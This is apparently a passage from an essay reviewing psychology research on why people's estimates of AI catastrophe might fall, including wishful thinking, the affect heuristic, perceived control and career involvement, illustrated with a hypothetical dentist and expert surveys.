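The fourth experiment is the most relevant to p(doom). People who had to name the card chose a card nearly 35 percentage points more often when it would win than when it would lose. Others saw the same decks but rated likelihood by moving a marker along a line from "was definitely Z" to "was definitely Y", and their average ratings differed by only 5 points between winning and losing. That difference was close to statistical significance with only about two dozen people, so a small bias in likelihood judgments is still possible.

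In the last experiment, 44 students used two such scales for every card, one for their "statistical assessment" and the other for their "hunch or intuition". Only the hunches showed a bias, even though the instructions never suggested that hunches should be hopeful. But the bias came entirely from the cards that won money. Even in their hunches, students rated a card that would lose a dollar as no less likely than one that would do nothing. This makes it hard to use the experiment to explain how dread lowers a risk estimate. The result is also the reverse of what the Engelmann experiments found, where possible losses produced wishful thinking and possible gains did not.

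### Contests without known odds

Card players' likelihood judgments may be so resistant to wishes because the players can work out the probability from the deck. Someone who hears that half the cards are marked has little to do except say "50%". *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, by Park, Windschitl and colleagues, used sport to test whether wishes still affect predictions more than likelihood judgments when people can't work out the probability so easily.

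Researchers showed 269 students about six minutes of a college basketball game. A coin toss had assigned each student to the red or the white team, and students would get a candy bar if their team won. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the white team had the ball but trailed by a point. Some students then predicted which team would win, and the rest said which was more likely to win. Their own team was the choice of 75% of the students asked for a prediction, compared with 49% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

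Both questions allowed only two answers, "red" or "white", so the contrast can't come from picking an option versus using a sliding scale, which was Windschitl and colleagues' explanation in 2010. Park and colleagues therefore revised the theory. They now think people understand a question about what will happen as leaving some room for a hunch, and a question about what is likely as more strictly about the evidence. In a separate study, people who imagined a coworker asking about a football game rated "Which team will win?" as modestly more of a request for a hunch than "Which team is more likely to win?"

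Nearly all of the difference between the questions came from students whose team was losing. Most students assigned to the red team, which was ahead, chose it whichever question they were asked. Among students assigned to the white team, 74% of those asked to predict the winner chose white, compared with 31% of those asked which team was more likely to win.

Park and colleagues found the same pattern in an obstacle race. One athlete, Hobie, led throughout and another, Cody, followed close behind. Of the people assigned to Cody, 82% predicted that he would win, but 44% said he was the more likely winner.

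This time, the likelihood judgments were biased as well. Only 15% of the people assigned to Hobie thought Cody was more likely to win, compared with 44% of Cody's supporters. Participants' assigned athlete also affected the numerical chances they gave later, but they had already made a forecast by then and may have chosen numbers to match it. The basketball students' numbers showed no clear effect.

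Park and colleagues' two contests differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why the wish affected likelihood judgments in only one of them. One possibility is that the threat of an unpleasant task distorts judgment more than the prospect of a treat. The basketball students stood to gain a candy bar, while people whose athlete lost the race had to write about a time they had lost at something. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same contest with both kinds of stake.

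### Toy cars and robots

The biased-guessing account implies that chance is important, because chance makes a prediction feel arbitrary. But people are often uncertain because they lack knowledge rather than because the outcome is random. Uncertainty about AI is largely of this kind, since much of it concerns how systems work and what future ones will do. In *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Windschitl, Miller and colleagues ran six studies that mixed uncertainty from chance ("aleatory") with uncertainty from missing knowledge ("epistemic").

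In the first, 53 students predicted races between toy cars. They could handle the cars and look for signs of speed, such as weight or damage. Each student belonged to a team and earned points towards a snack whenever one of that team's cars won. Some races were on smooth tracks and others on a board covered in bumps and posts, which made upsets more common. When two cars looked equally fast, the yellow team's supporters picked the yellow car in 75% of their predictions, and the blue team's supporters picked it in 43%. When one car looked clearly faster, people mostly chose it, and the gap between the teams was 8 points or less.

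The bumps made no reliable difference to the bias, even when the experimenters added many more. A sign above the course reading "Opportunity Parkway" had no more effect than one reading "Hazard Parkway". Windschitl and colleagues then wrote a computer game in which two robots competed to find the grid with more squares of a given colour. Participants saw the grids for four seconds, too briefly to count the squares, and had to do a tedious spelling task whenever their robot lost. The bias was about 13 points with no randomness in the rules, and adding a random element raised it to 20.

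Windschitl and colleagues pooled their studies and estimated the effect of a wish on predictions at 1.11 standard deviations, which is large by the standards of psychology. In the first car study, the predictions of the two teams' supporters differed by about 14 points on average. The result removes a limit on the sceptical case, because wishful predictions are clearly not confined to coin-flips and impossible trivia.

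The 1.11 describes predictions alone, so it doesn't establish that wishes change stated probabilities. Windschitl and colleagues asked for likelihood judgments in only one of the studies and reported the results in a supplement. The evidence that wishes affect stated probabilities comes from elsewhere, chiefly the dart games and the obstacle race, and it points to a smaller and less dependable effect. When people could read the odds off a deck, there was almost no effect.

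### "We will be fine" and "my p(doom) is 5%"

"We will be fine" is a prediction and "my p(doom) is 5%" is a likelihood judgment, so on this view wishes should affect the first more than the second. The two can conflict even among professionals. Park and colleagues mention a 2020 study of petroleum experts, many of whom predicted that a well would succeed after putting its chance of success below 30%. Similarly, someone could predict that humanity will be fine but, when asked for a probability, give catastrophe a 60% chance. A survey that asked only for predictions would make her look much more hopeful than her probabilities justify.

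The basketball and race results suggest that this gap will mostly appear among people who think catastrophe more likely than not. Ruth began at 20%, so her evidence already favoured the guess "we will be fine", and wishing would have had little effect on it. A fall from 20% to 12% doesn't change which outcome she should predict, so any wishful thinking would have to be in the number itself, where the sceptics expect the least of it.

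In the fourth card experiment, people rated a losing card 2.4 points less likely than a neutral one. If dread moved Ruth's estimate by about that much, it would explain less than a third of her eight-point fall. The comparison is rough because the stake was a dollar and the cards had known odds, mostly near 50%.

Ruth also has nothing to count when she estimates her p(doom), whereas the card players could count the marked cards in a deck, which seems to have protected them from wishful thinking. Geoffrey Hinton called such figures a wild guess. If Ruth arrives at hers by asking what feels right, it may have more in common with answers on the hunch scale than with those on the statistical one.

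Like the Engelmann experiments, the sceptical ones are short, and participants had little chance to look for evidence. Krizan and Windschitl acknowledge that a wish can affect people's estimates more slowly, over weeks or years, by influencing which newspapers they subscribe to and what they remember. Even in the laboratory, Klein found that people with $15 riding on a contestant gave biased probabilities only after seeing the result of an opening round, which gave them some evidence to interpret. Ruth had five months in which to choose what to read about AI and whom to believe.

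## The view that risk estimates follow liking: the affect heuristic

Suppose Ruth, a dentist, starts using a chatbot in February to write to her patients. It saves her an hour a day, and once it flags that she has booked a child for another patient's root canal. By June she is fond of it. When a friend asks her how dangerous AI is, she thinks of her chatbot before she thinks of any argument, and a 12% chance of catastrophe feels about right to her.

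Ruth could reach 12% this way even if she had no preference about the future of humanity, because her feelings about AI have changed without any change in her wishes. Psychologists call this process the affect heuristic. Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad, and a heuristic is a mental shortcut, in this case judging how risky or useful a thing is by how much one likes it.

Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, propose that people attach good and bad feelings to their mental images of things and draw on all these feelings to make judgments. Relying on feelings is quicker than listing pros and cons, especially when the question is hard. It isn't always a mistake, and they cite the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who argued that such feelings make decisions faster and more accurate, and that people who have lost them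 through brain damage make worse decisions.

Wishful thinking and the affect heuristic lead to opposite predictions about frightened people. If dread makes people wishful, more dread should lower Ruth's estimate. But dread is also a bad feeling about AI, and if she judges the risk by that feeling, her estimate should rise. The affect heuristic also allows Ruth's mood to improve before she lowers her estimate. She may have begun to sleep better in May because her neighbour's dog moved away, felt less gloomy about everything, including AI, and then lowered her estimate.

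### Why risky things seem useless

The idea grew out of surveys in which people who thought something was risky tended to think it had little benefit. Respondents rated cigarettes, alcohol and food additives as dangerous and not very useful, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as useful and fairly safe. This was odd because actual risk and benefit probably rise together, if they are related at all, since people tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless.

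In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) measured the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in two ways and found it robust. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic concluded that people confound risk and benefit.

Apart from liking, a possible explanation is that people subtract the benefits from the harms when asked about risk. Someone asked how risky X-rays are might say "not very, considering what they're for". She would be answering a slightly different question, using careful reasoning rather than her feelings. Alhakami and Slovic could not rule this out from their data, so they and Finucane designed two experiments that might.

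### Ratings against the clock

In the first experiment, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants, for their risk to Australian society and separately for their benefit. About half had 5.2 seconds for each rating, after which the computer beeped until they answered. Hurrying people should weaken the inverse relation between the two ratings if it comes from subtracting benefits from harms, which takes thought, but strengthen it if it comes from people consulting their feelings.

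Students' risk and benefit ratings were slightly more opposed when they had to hurry. Finucane and colleagues calculated the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings, where −1 means perfectly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The average was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, even on a test that counts only differences in the predicted direction.

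Comparing different students' ratings of the same item gave a clearer result. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and it was more negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items. Hurried students who rated alcohol riskier strongly tended to rate it less beneficial (−0.71), while the correlation among unhurried students was close to zero (0.07).

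Even the unhurried students took only about 5.5 seconds over each risk rating, against 4.4 for the hurried ones, so both groups judged quickly. The results may apply well to people who answer a survey question about human extinction on the spot, but they apply less well to someone who has argued about AI for years, and perhaps to Ruth, who had five months.

### Reading about benefits and revising risks

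In the second experiment, more than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a paragraph about each technology and rated it again. Depending on the group, the paragraphs described only high risks, only low risks, only high benefits or only low benefits. For example, the paragraph on the low benefits of nuclear power covered its small share of American electricity and the alternatives to it, but not accidents or waste.

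Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. The experiment produced twelve such comparisons, one for each technology in each group, and in ten of them the rating of the attribute students had not read about moved as the affect heuristic predicts. In the other two, students who read that nuclear power or food preservatives had few benefits did not then judge them riskier.

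Individual responses varied a lot around the averages. A paragraph changed the rating it was meant to change, in the intended direction, only half the time. When it did, the student's other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%. So a student's feelings about a technology seem to influence their ratings without fully determining them.

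If dangerous and useless things tend to get banned, a student who learns that a legal technology has large benefits has a slight reason to suspect that it is risky, since people may be tolerating the risk for the sake of the benefits. The students generally judged such technologies less risky instead. Some of them, though, may have taken a glowing paragraph as a sign that the researchers approved of the technology, and adjusted both ratings out of deference.

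The main result has held up. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) reports two larger studies that repeated the experiment and again found a strong negative relation between judged risk and judged benefit across the three technologies. As in the original experiment, emphasising low benefits did not change judged risk. The most useful addition is evidence that the relation can depend on a person's mood, where that mood has nothing to do with the technology.

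Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit whether people judged the two together or separately, and in areas as different as health and economic risk. The strength of the relation was related to people's cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to question one's first answer.

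The relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit can be weak, though. In *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic*, a study of unlawful file-sharing, the correlation was −0.15 for music and −0.20 for eBooks. For music, perceived benefit therefore accounts for only about 2% of the variation in perceived risk.

### How the public and AI researchers rate AI

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (*Misalignments in AI Perception*, 2024) put similar questions about AI to about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. Each person rated 15 scenarios about what AI will do in the next ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71 that ranged from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". They rated how likely each scenario was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall, which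 the researchers call its value. The researchers converted all the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

The experts rated the scenarios as more likely than the public did (25 versus 13 on average), less risky (19 versus 35) and more useful (15 versus −5). They were also less negative overall (−4 versus −20). Experts may see less risk because they like AI more, know more about it, or have other reasons, such as a career that depends on it. The researchers recruited many of the experts through their own professional networks, and only 57 of the 119 called themselves experts or recognised authorities in the field.

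The table has two kinds of correlations. Correlations across people show whether people who give higher risk ratings than others also give lower benefit ratings. Correlations across scenarios show whether scenarios rated riskier on average are also rated less useful.

| | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit, across people | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Risk and benefit, across scenarios | −0.52 | −0.53 |
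| Likelihood and value, across people | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Likelihood and value, across scenarios | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Weight of benefit in a person's overall value rating | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Weight of risk in a person's overall value rating | −0.36 | −0.20 |

The public's overall opinion of AI depended about twice as much on perceived benefit as on perceived risk, and the experts' opinion about three times as much. For people who rely on the affect heuristic, a useful product should therefore improve feelings about AI more than an equally large reassurance about AI's dangers would.

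The inverse relation across people was about twice as strong in the public as among the experts, as one would expect if people who know less about a technology rely more on their feelings about it. This explanation is uncertain, because across scenarios the relation was the same in both groups.

### Other reasons for the inverse relation

Some uses of AI may be both safer and more useful than others. Both groups in the Brauner survey rated AI that makes medical diagnoses as more useful and less risky than AI that supervises people's private lives, and they may be right. This would explain only the correlations across scenarios.

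The choice of scenarios can also create an inverse relation between risk and usefulness where none exists. Researchers who want an interesting list will leave out futures that are neither risky nor useful, such as AI that names paint colours. Among the rest, nearly all the scenarios that aren't useful will be risky, because they would otherwise have been left out. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, and Brauner and colleagues list it as a limitation of their survey.

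The choice of scenarios cannot easily explain why the same people who see more risk in AI also see less benefit. But people can have good reasons for holding both opinions. Someone who thinks AI systems make a lot of mistakes should expect them to be less useful and more dangerous. Brauner and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people want their opinions to be consistent. On this account, a person may first decide that AI is dangerous and then play down its benefits to match.

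Experiments can separate these possibilities better than surveys can. The Oregon experiment randomly assigned students to read about benefits or risks, so neither real differences between technologies nor the students' earlier opinions can explain why the groups' ratings moved differently. Students could still have inferred something from what they read. Changing people's mood leaves much less room for inference, because a good mood contains no information about nuclear power. The mood result in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* is therefore the best evidence that feelings themselves affect people's judgments. The Brauner surveys manipulated neither reading material nor mood, so their correlations for AI fit the affect heuristic but give little reason to prefer it to the other explanations.

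### Whether liking changes probabilities

Almost all of this research asks people how risky something is, whereas p(doom) is a probability. A risk rating combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, plus any general unease the person feels, so it can differ from a probability estimate. In the Brauner survey, the public rated the destruction of humanity by AI as less risky than AI supervising their private lives (42 against 67), which makes sense only if "risky" partly means "likely to happen to me".

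Brauner and colleagues asked the public about likelihood separately, and across the 71 scenarios the answers had almost no relation to how much people liked the scenarios (a correlation of 0.05). People gave one of their highest likelihood ratings (68) to criminals misusing AI, which was also the scenario they liked least (−66). If liking or wishing had a strong effect on stated probabilities, people should have rated pleasant futures as likelier than unpleasant ones. The test is crude, because misuse by criminals really is likely, and real differences like that could mask a bias. Still, the result agrees with the card experiments, in which wishes changed people's predictions but barely changed their probabilities.

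The relation was modest among the experts. They tended to rate the scenarios they liked as likelier (0.27), and those with a better opinion of AI expected more of the scenarios to happen (0.39). This may be wishful thinking, or the experts may be better informed about which useful applications are close. Experts who are confident in AI's progress may also expect more from it, both good and bad.

The experts were much more negative than the public about the destruction of humanity (−81 against −43) and thought it much less likely (−76 against −20). These are positions on a rating scale, not percentages, and they refer only to the next ten years, so they can't be compared with Ruth's 20%. Only about 25 of the experts would have rated this scenario. Strangely, the public on average rated the destruction of humanity as slightly less useless than AI that makes art for sale (−29 against −38). Some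 of them may have been answering a long list quickly, which is when people would be expected to rely most on a general feeling about AI.

### What liking a chatbot should do to p(doom)

If the affect heuristic extends to probabilities, a good experience with a chatbot should lower a person's estimate of AI catastrophe. But the experience justifies very little change. Suppose Ruth thinks her five months with her chatbot had a 95% chance of being this pleasant if AI is going to end well, and a 90% chance if it is going to end in catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should fall from 20% to about 19%. The two probabilities are close because companies have reason to sell agreeable products in either case, and because the arguments for catastrophe are mostly about systems far more capable than the one that writes to her patients.

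An impressive chatbot could be a reason to raise one's estimate of the risk, as the "scary smart" model was in Carlsmith's example. When people find a new model both brilliant and charming, the affect heuristic predicts that their estimates will fall, while Carlsmith's reasoning implies that many of them should raise their estimates. Such a model therefore provides a better test than a chatbot that is merely pleasant.

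In the Oregon results and their replication, students who learned that a technology had few benefits did not judge it riskier. If the same holds for AI, a helpful chatbot will lower people's risk estimates, while a useless one will leave them unchanged. Over several years, someone who used both good and bad products would gradually lower their estimate without any wishful thinking. An observer could easily mistake this for selective updating.

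Evidence on familiarity with AI is mixed. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers only the German public sample, Brauner and colleagues report that people who felt more able to understand and use AI rated AI scenarios as somewhat less risky (a correlation of −0.18) and more useful (0.27). They also cite a meta-analysis in which familiarity went with lower perceived risk from AI built for specific tasks. But in a 2024 study by Lee and others, which they also cite, people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in AI. None of these findings is about p(doom), and the correlations don't show whether using AI made people like it or liking it made them use it.

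Memory could also explain why risk estimates seem to follow liking. After five months Ruth can recall dozens of occasions when AI behaved well and hardly any when it did harm. Newswise, a research news service, summarises an experiment by Emir Efendić in which 143 people judged various risks. Their judgments were more strongly linked to how easily they could recall cases than to their feelings, although recalling cases also changed their feelings. A dentist who remembers only helpful chatbots might therefore lower her estimate even if she found them tiresome.

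A direct test would randomly assign people to spend several weeks with either a friendly chatbot or a curt, irritating one with the same abilities, and ask for their estimates of AI catastrophe before and after. Both groups would learn the same things about what AI can do and have the same stake in human survival, so lower estimates in the friendly group would suggest an effect of liking rather than of evidence or wishful thinking. The experimenters would also need to ask people which harms they remember, because an irritating chatbot might bring more of them to mind.

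Without such an experiment, Ruth can check whether her view of AI's benefits has also changed. The safety test could have lowered her estimate, but it gave her no particular reason to expect more from AI in medicine or science. If she now thinks AI is more likely to cure cancer, and she has read nothing about cancer since January, her fondness for the chatbot becomes a more plausible explanation for the 12%. The check is less useful if she has spent those months hoping for a cure, because hope could also have raised that expectation. Either explanation requires something to have changed since January. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, a study of thinking styles, mentions earlier research that measured people's judgments of risk and benefit twice, two years apart, and found them moderately stable. If Ruth felt the same about AI in June as in January, the affect heuristic does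 not explain the change in her estimate.

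## The view that control and personal involvement lower estimates

In April, Ruth joins a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. She likes AI no better than she did in January, but she now writes to politicians, knows people who work on the problem, and no longer feels like a bystander. By June she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%. Psychologists are familiar with this pattern, in which people tend to give lower estimates for dangers they think they can influence.

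Perceived control is the belief that one's own actions, or those of one's group, can change the outcome. It can lower an estimate for good reason. A driver who starts wearing a seat belt is right to think she is less likely to die in a crash. Psychologists call the belief an illusion of control when it is false and people expect to succeed more often than the facts warrant. This matters for AI because many of the feared catastrophes begin with developers who wrongly think they control a system.

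### What joining a campaign can justify

Whether Ruth's 12% reflects real control is partly a matter of arithmetic:

chance of catastrophe = chance without the campaign × (1 − share of catastrophes the campaign prevents)

If the chance without the campaign is 20%, the campaign has to prevent 40% of catastrophes to bring it down to 12%, which is a lot but not absurd for a movement that gets its laws passed. But the group was already campaigning in January, so Ruth's 20% should have allowed for its work. The only change in April was that Ruth, a dentist, joined. If she raises the group's chance of success by one in 100,000, her joining lowers the risk by about 0.0002 percentage points, even if success would make catastrophe impossible.

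She may also have learned something since April, for example that ministers return the group's calls. This evidence could justify a much larger fall in her estimate, but no larger than it would justify for a friend who read the same thing in a newspaper.

The calculation is different for the few people with real power over AI. If the head of an AI company cancels a dangerous model, she lowers the risk herself and can lower her estimate to match. But she should count the cancellation only once, so if she already expected in January to cancel the model, her January estimate should have been lower.

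### Students who expect to be luckier than their classmates

Most research on control and optimism builds on a 1980 paper in which Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances with their classmates' and coined the term "unrealistic optimism". In a follow-up, *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1982), he asked 100 students how likely they were, compared with their peers, to suffer each of 45 threats to health or life. For 34 of the threats, the students on average rated their own chances below average. Any one student might be right, but the students as a group can't be at lower risk than their own average.

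Students were more optimistic about hazards they thought people could control, hazards they had never experienced, and hazards they believed appear in childhood, presumably because they thought they had already escaped that last kind. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, and much of the argument about it is over whether people could control it.

Asking people to compare their own risk with the average can make them look more optimistic than they are. Suppose six people in a hundred will get a disease, and everyone already knows whether they are one of the six. The other 94 truthfully answer "slightly less likely than average", or −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. For the answers to average zero, the six would have to answer about +16, but the scale stops at +3, so the group would appear optimistic although nobody in it was mistaken.

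Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd (2001), in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, cite some evidence that scales with fewer options produce more apparent bias. They also note that a person can feel safer than others either by lowering her estimate of her own risk or by raising her estimate of theirs, and that researchers can't tell which from a single comparative question. Where researchers know the true risks, overestimating other people's risk seems to be the larger error. Helweg-Larsen's *Overview of Moderators* describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled high blood pressure. They thought they were less likely than similar people to have a heart attack, but they still overestimated their own risk.

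### How closely control and optimism go together

An early version of Helweg-Larsen and Klein's meta-analysis on perceived control covered 21 studies. It found a correlation of 0.49 between feeling in control and thinking oneself safer than others, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd. Taken at face value, differences in perceived control would account for about a quarter of the variation in optimism. The published version, Klein and Helweg-Larsen's *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (2002), covered 27 independent samples and again found a significant relationship. Its strength depended on people's nationality, whether they were students, their risk status and how the researchers measured optimism, so one can't assume that the correlation would also be 0.49 for AI.

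Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's explanation is that people expect to take more precautions than others do. A woman who thinks she has a lot of control over whether she catches HIV will probably think her own risk is low. As this explanation predicts, feeling in control mostly seems to change people's estimates of their own risk, not of other people's. Causation could also run the other way, since someone who has decided for other reasons that she is safe may conclude that she is in control.

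Studies of COVID-19 found a similar pattern in a real emergency. *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking* reports on more than 8,600 people, who thought they had a fair amount of control over catching the virus and very little over how ill it would make them. They were optimistic about both, but more than twice as optimistic about avoiding infection (0.80 standard deviations against 0.35). Perceived control explained only part of the difference. In *Risk perception and optimism during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, people were most optimistic about not infecting others. They do have some control over that, but they may also have wanted to sound considerate.

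None of this applies easily to human extinction. Ruth can think she is a safer driver than her neighbour, but she can't think she is less likely than her neighbour to die in a disaster that kills everyone. Her precautions protect her only if they protect the neighbour too. When people feel that events are beyond their control, their optimism can turn into pessimism. Menon, Kyung and Agrawal (2009) found that people tended to think themselves worse off than others in areas they saw as less controllable. In *The bright side of pessimism*, people asked about their own future rated their risks below average, while people asked about their country's future rated its risks above those of other developed countries. The second group also felt less personal control, and those who felt less control expected greater economic risks. A person who feels in control of her own life may therefore not feel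 in control of AI, unless something like Ruth's campaign changes that.

### Does choosing a lottery ticket make people feel lucky?

A 1975 study by Langer is the best-known evidence that people can feel in control when they are not. People who had chosen their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or swap it than people who had been given one, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Readers took this to mean that choosing a ticket made people think they were more likely to win.

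Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020) point out in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* that people who chose their lottery tickets may just have liked them. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, and a person who picks a favourite player will want to keep that ticket. People may also have expected to regret giving up a ticket they had chosen if it won.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first seven, people either chose their own lottery numbers or colours or received random ones. Those who chose did not feel more likely to win, nor did they bet more, even when the rules left the odds vague. In another experiment, where people could bet up to 50 cents, participants did respond to control when they had some. When all six numbers had a 35% chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. When the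 chances ranged from 10% to 60%, choosers could pick the best number, and they bet 25 cents on average while the others bet 20.

An apparent illusion of control did show up when the experimenters asked for probabilities. In a lottery with three identical boxes, people who had chosen their box gave it a 35.6% chance on average, and people who had been given one gave it 32.1%. But about three-quarters of participants said their box had exactly a one-in-three chance. Klusowski and colleagues suspected that the rest had favourites from the start. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will pick it if she can and then rate it highly, even though choosing it didn't change her estimate. To check, they ran two experiments in which they asked some people for their estimates before anyone had a box. In these, 33% and 26% already thought the boxes had unequal chances, despite having just read that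 the chances were equal. People's estimates for their favourite box were no higher after they had chosen.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control*, found a fairly large average effect of 0.62 standard deviations. It covers several factors that researchers think produce the illusion, while the 17 experiments tested only choice, so both results can be right. But choice was the classic example of such a factor, and large preregistered experiments have found little support for it. It would therefore be rash to assume that making the decisions is enough to make AI developers feel safe.

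The lottery experiments also suggest a problem in comparing campaigners with other people. If campaigners had lower estimates than bystanders, that might be because campaigning gave them a sense of control. Or they might be like the people who believed in the middle box, and have joined because they already thought campaigns worked.

### When a high estimate is painful to hold

Personal involvement means having one's work, income or identity tied to the thing one is judging. It differs from control, since a junior engineer may have no say in what her company builds and still find it very uncomfortable to think that the product could end the human race.

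The model of dread in which Ruth settled at q = p − aL/c can accommodate this. Suppose that believing in the danger costs a person b in self-respect for each unit of probability, on top of the dread. The total cost becomes

total = aLq + bq + (c/2)(q − p)²

and the best belief is

q = p − (aL + b)/c

If the evidence supports 20%, an engineer with Ruth's dread and a b/c of 5 points settles at 7% instead of 12%. These numbers are also invented.

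Income is a less obvious part of b than pride is. An employee who privately thinks the risk is 20% keeps her salary unless she resigns or makes trouble, so pay should distort her belief mainly when she feels the belief would oblige her to leave.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped to create modern AI, has described feeling this discomfort. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, published in August 2023, he recalls reading a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of superhuman machines. He understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career, and he went on feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". Accepting the danger, he writes, means questioning the value of one's work and of oneself, and people will tend to brush the thought aside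 or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He told TIME that it was like finding out you had been building a bomb.

His essay also gives ordinary reasons for his earlier calm. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its abilities impressed him. He then moved his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. New evidence adequately explains that revision. A motive is more useful for explaining why Russell's argument had so little effect on him for about three years, though the danger may instead have seemed abstract to him, as it did to Carlsmith.

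Bengio was also looking back from a position he had come to hold firmly, and people who have changed their minds are not impartial about their earlier selves. He says that biases probably still affect his thinking. Still, his case counts against any strong version of the motive account, because he became concerned even though his career and self-image gave him reasons not to. He writes in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", yet he remained concerned.

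### What AI experts know and what they fear

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about one in ten of the 1,090 he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. They rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but Field did not ask them for a p(doom).

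| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Field thinks that a lot of scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. He asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different AI systems would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. About 63% had at most heard of it. People more familiar with it tended to be less inclined to think catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Another term was "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.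 Of those who knew this term well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others.

A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers, and the safety researchers alone could have produced it. They make up 9% of the sample and scored about 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on whether the risks are overstated. If they were also two standard deviations more familiar with instrumental convergence, which is a reasonable guess, the difference between the groups would create a correlation of 0.09 × 0.91 × −1.4 × 2, or about −0.23. This would be true even if knowledge made no difference among the academics or among the engineers.

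Field's survey also included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages (three warnings about technology or AI and one ordinary news story) and then answered the questions again. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant. A short passage teaches people little, so the result neither supports nor refutes Field's view.

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) take the opposite view of knowledge in *Are the robots taking over?*, arguing that a lack of education about AI is one of the main reasons the public fears it. Two of the three work for an AI company, Holistic AI. Their argument is about laypeople who don't know what current systems can't do, while Field's is about engineers who don't know the arguments about future ones. Both could be right, in which case knowing more about AI has no single effect on p(doom).

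### Motive, knowledge or selection

If people who build AI do give lower estimates than others, there are at least three possible reasons. Their involvement may give them a motive to play down the danger, they may know something that makes the danger look smaller, or people who were worried may have chosen not to work on AI.

The survey provides little support for the motive account. Industry staff were slightly more inclined than academics to think the risks were overstated, but there were fewer than 20 industry staff, and a gap of 0.3 is about what chance would produce. They were also the group least inclined to call safety work a waste of time, which would be odd if they were protecting their employers. Academics and industry staff differ far more from the safety researchers than from each other.

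There is almost certainly a selection effect among the safety researchers. Most of them came to the survey through a fellowship in AI safety, and people who think the subject is silly rarely apply for one. Selection explains Bengio's calm less well, because when he began his research in 1986 he had no pressing worry about AI that could have drawn him into the field or kept him out.

The three explanations imply different timing. If selection explains a gap, future builders' estimates should already be low when they are students. If motive explains it, their estimates should fall after they take the job and recover some time after they leave. If their estimates fell because of something they learned, the estimates should stay low after they leave. These are only tendencies, because many people leave a job after their opinion of it has changed. In the Brauner surveys, academic AI experts saw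 less risk than the German public, but people answered only once, so the surveys can't separate the three explanations.

Even if people's estimates fell after they joined an AI company, this wouldn't prove a motive. People come to like things they see often, even when they have no stake in them, and software teams tend to stick with failing approaches they have already put work into. A better test would borrow Weinstein's method and ask staff at several AI companies how likely their own company's systems, and their rivals', are to cause a catastrophe. Familiarity and involvement could both make people favour their own company, but general knowledge of AI could not. Since the companies can't all be safer than one another, a gap in the same direction at every company would show bias even if no one knew the true risk.

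### People who join safety work

Someone who joins safety work gains a sense of control, which should lower her estimate, but she also takes a job that makes sense only if the danger is serious. If a high estimate gives her work meaning, b becomes negative in the formula. With b/c at −6 points, she settles on 18%, whereas dread alone would have led her to 12%.

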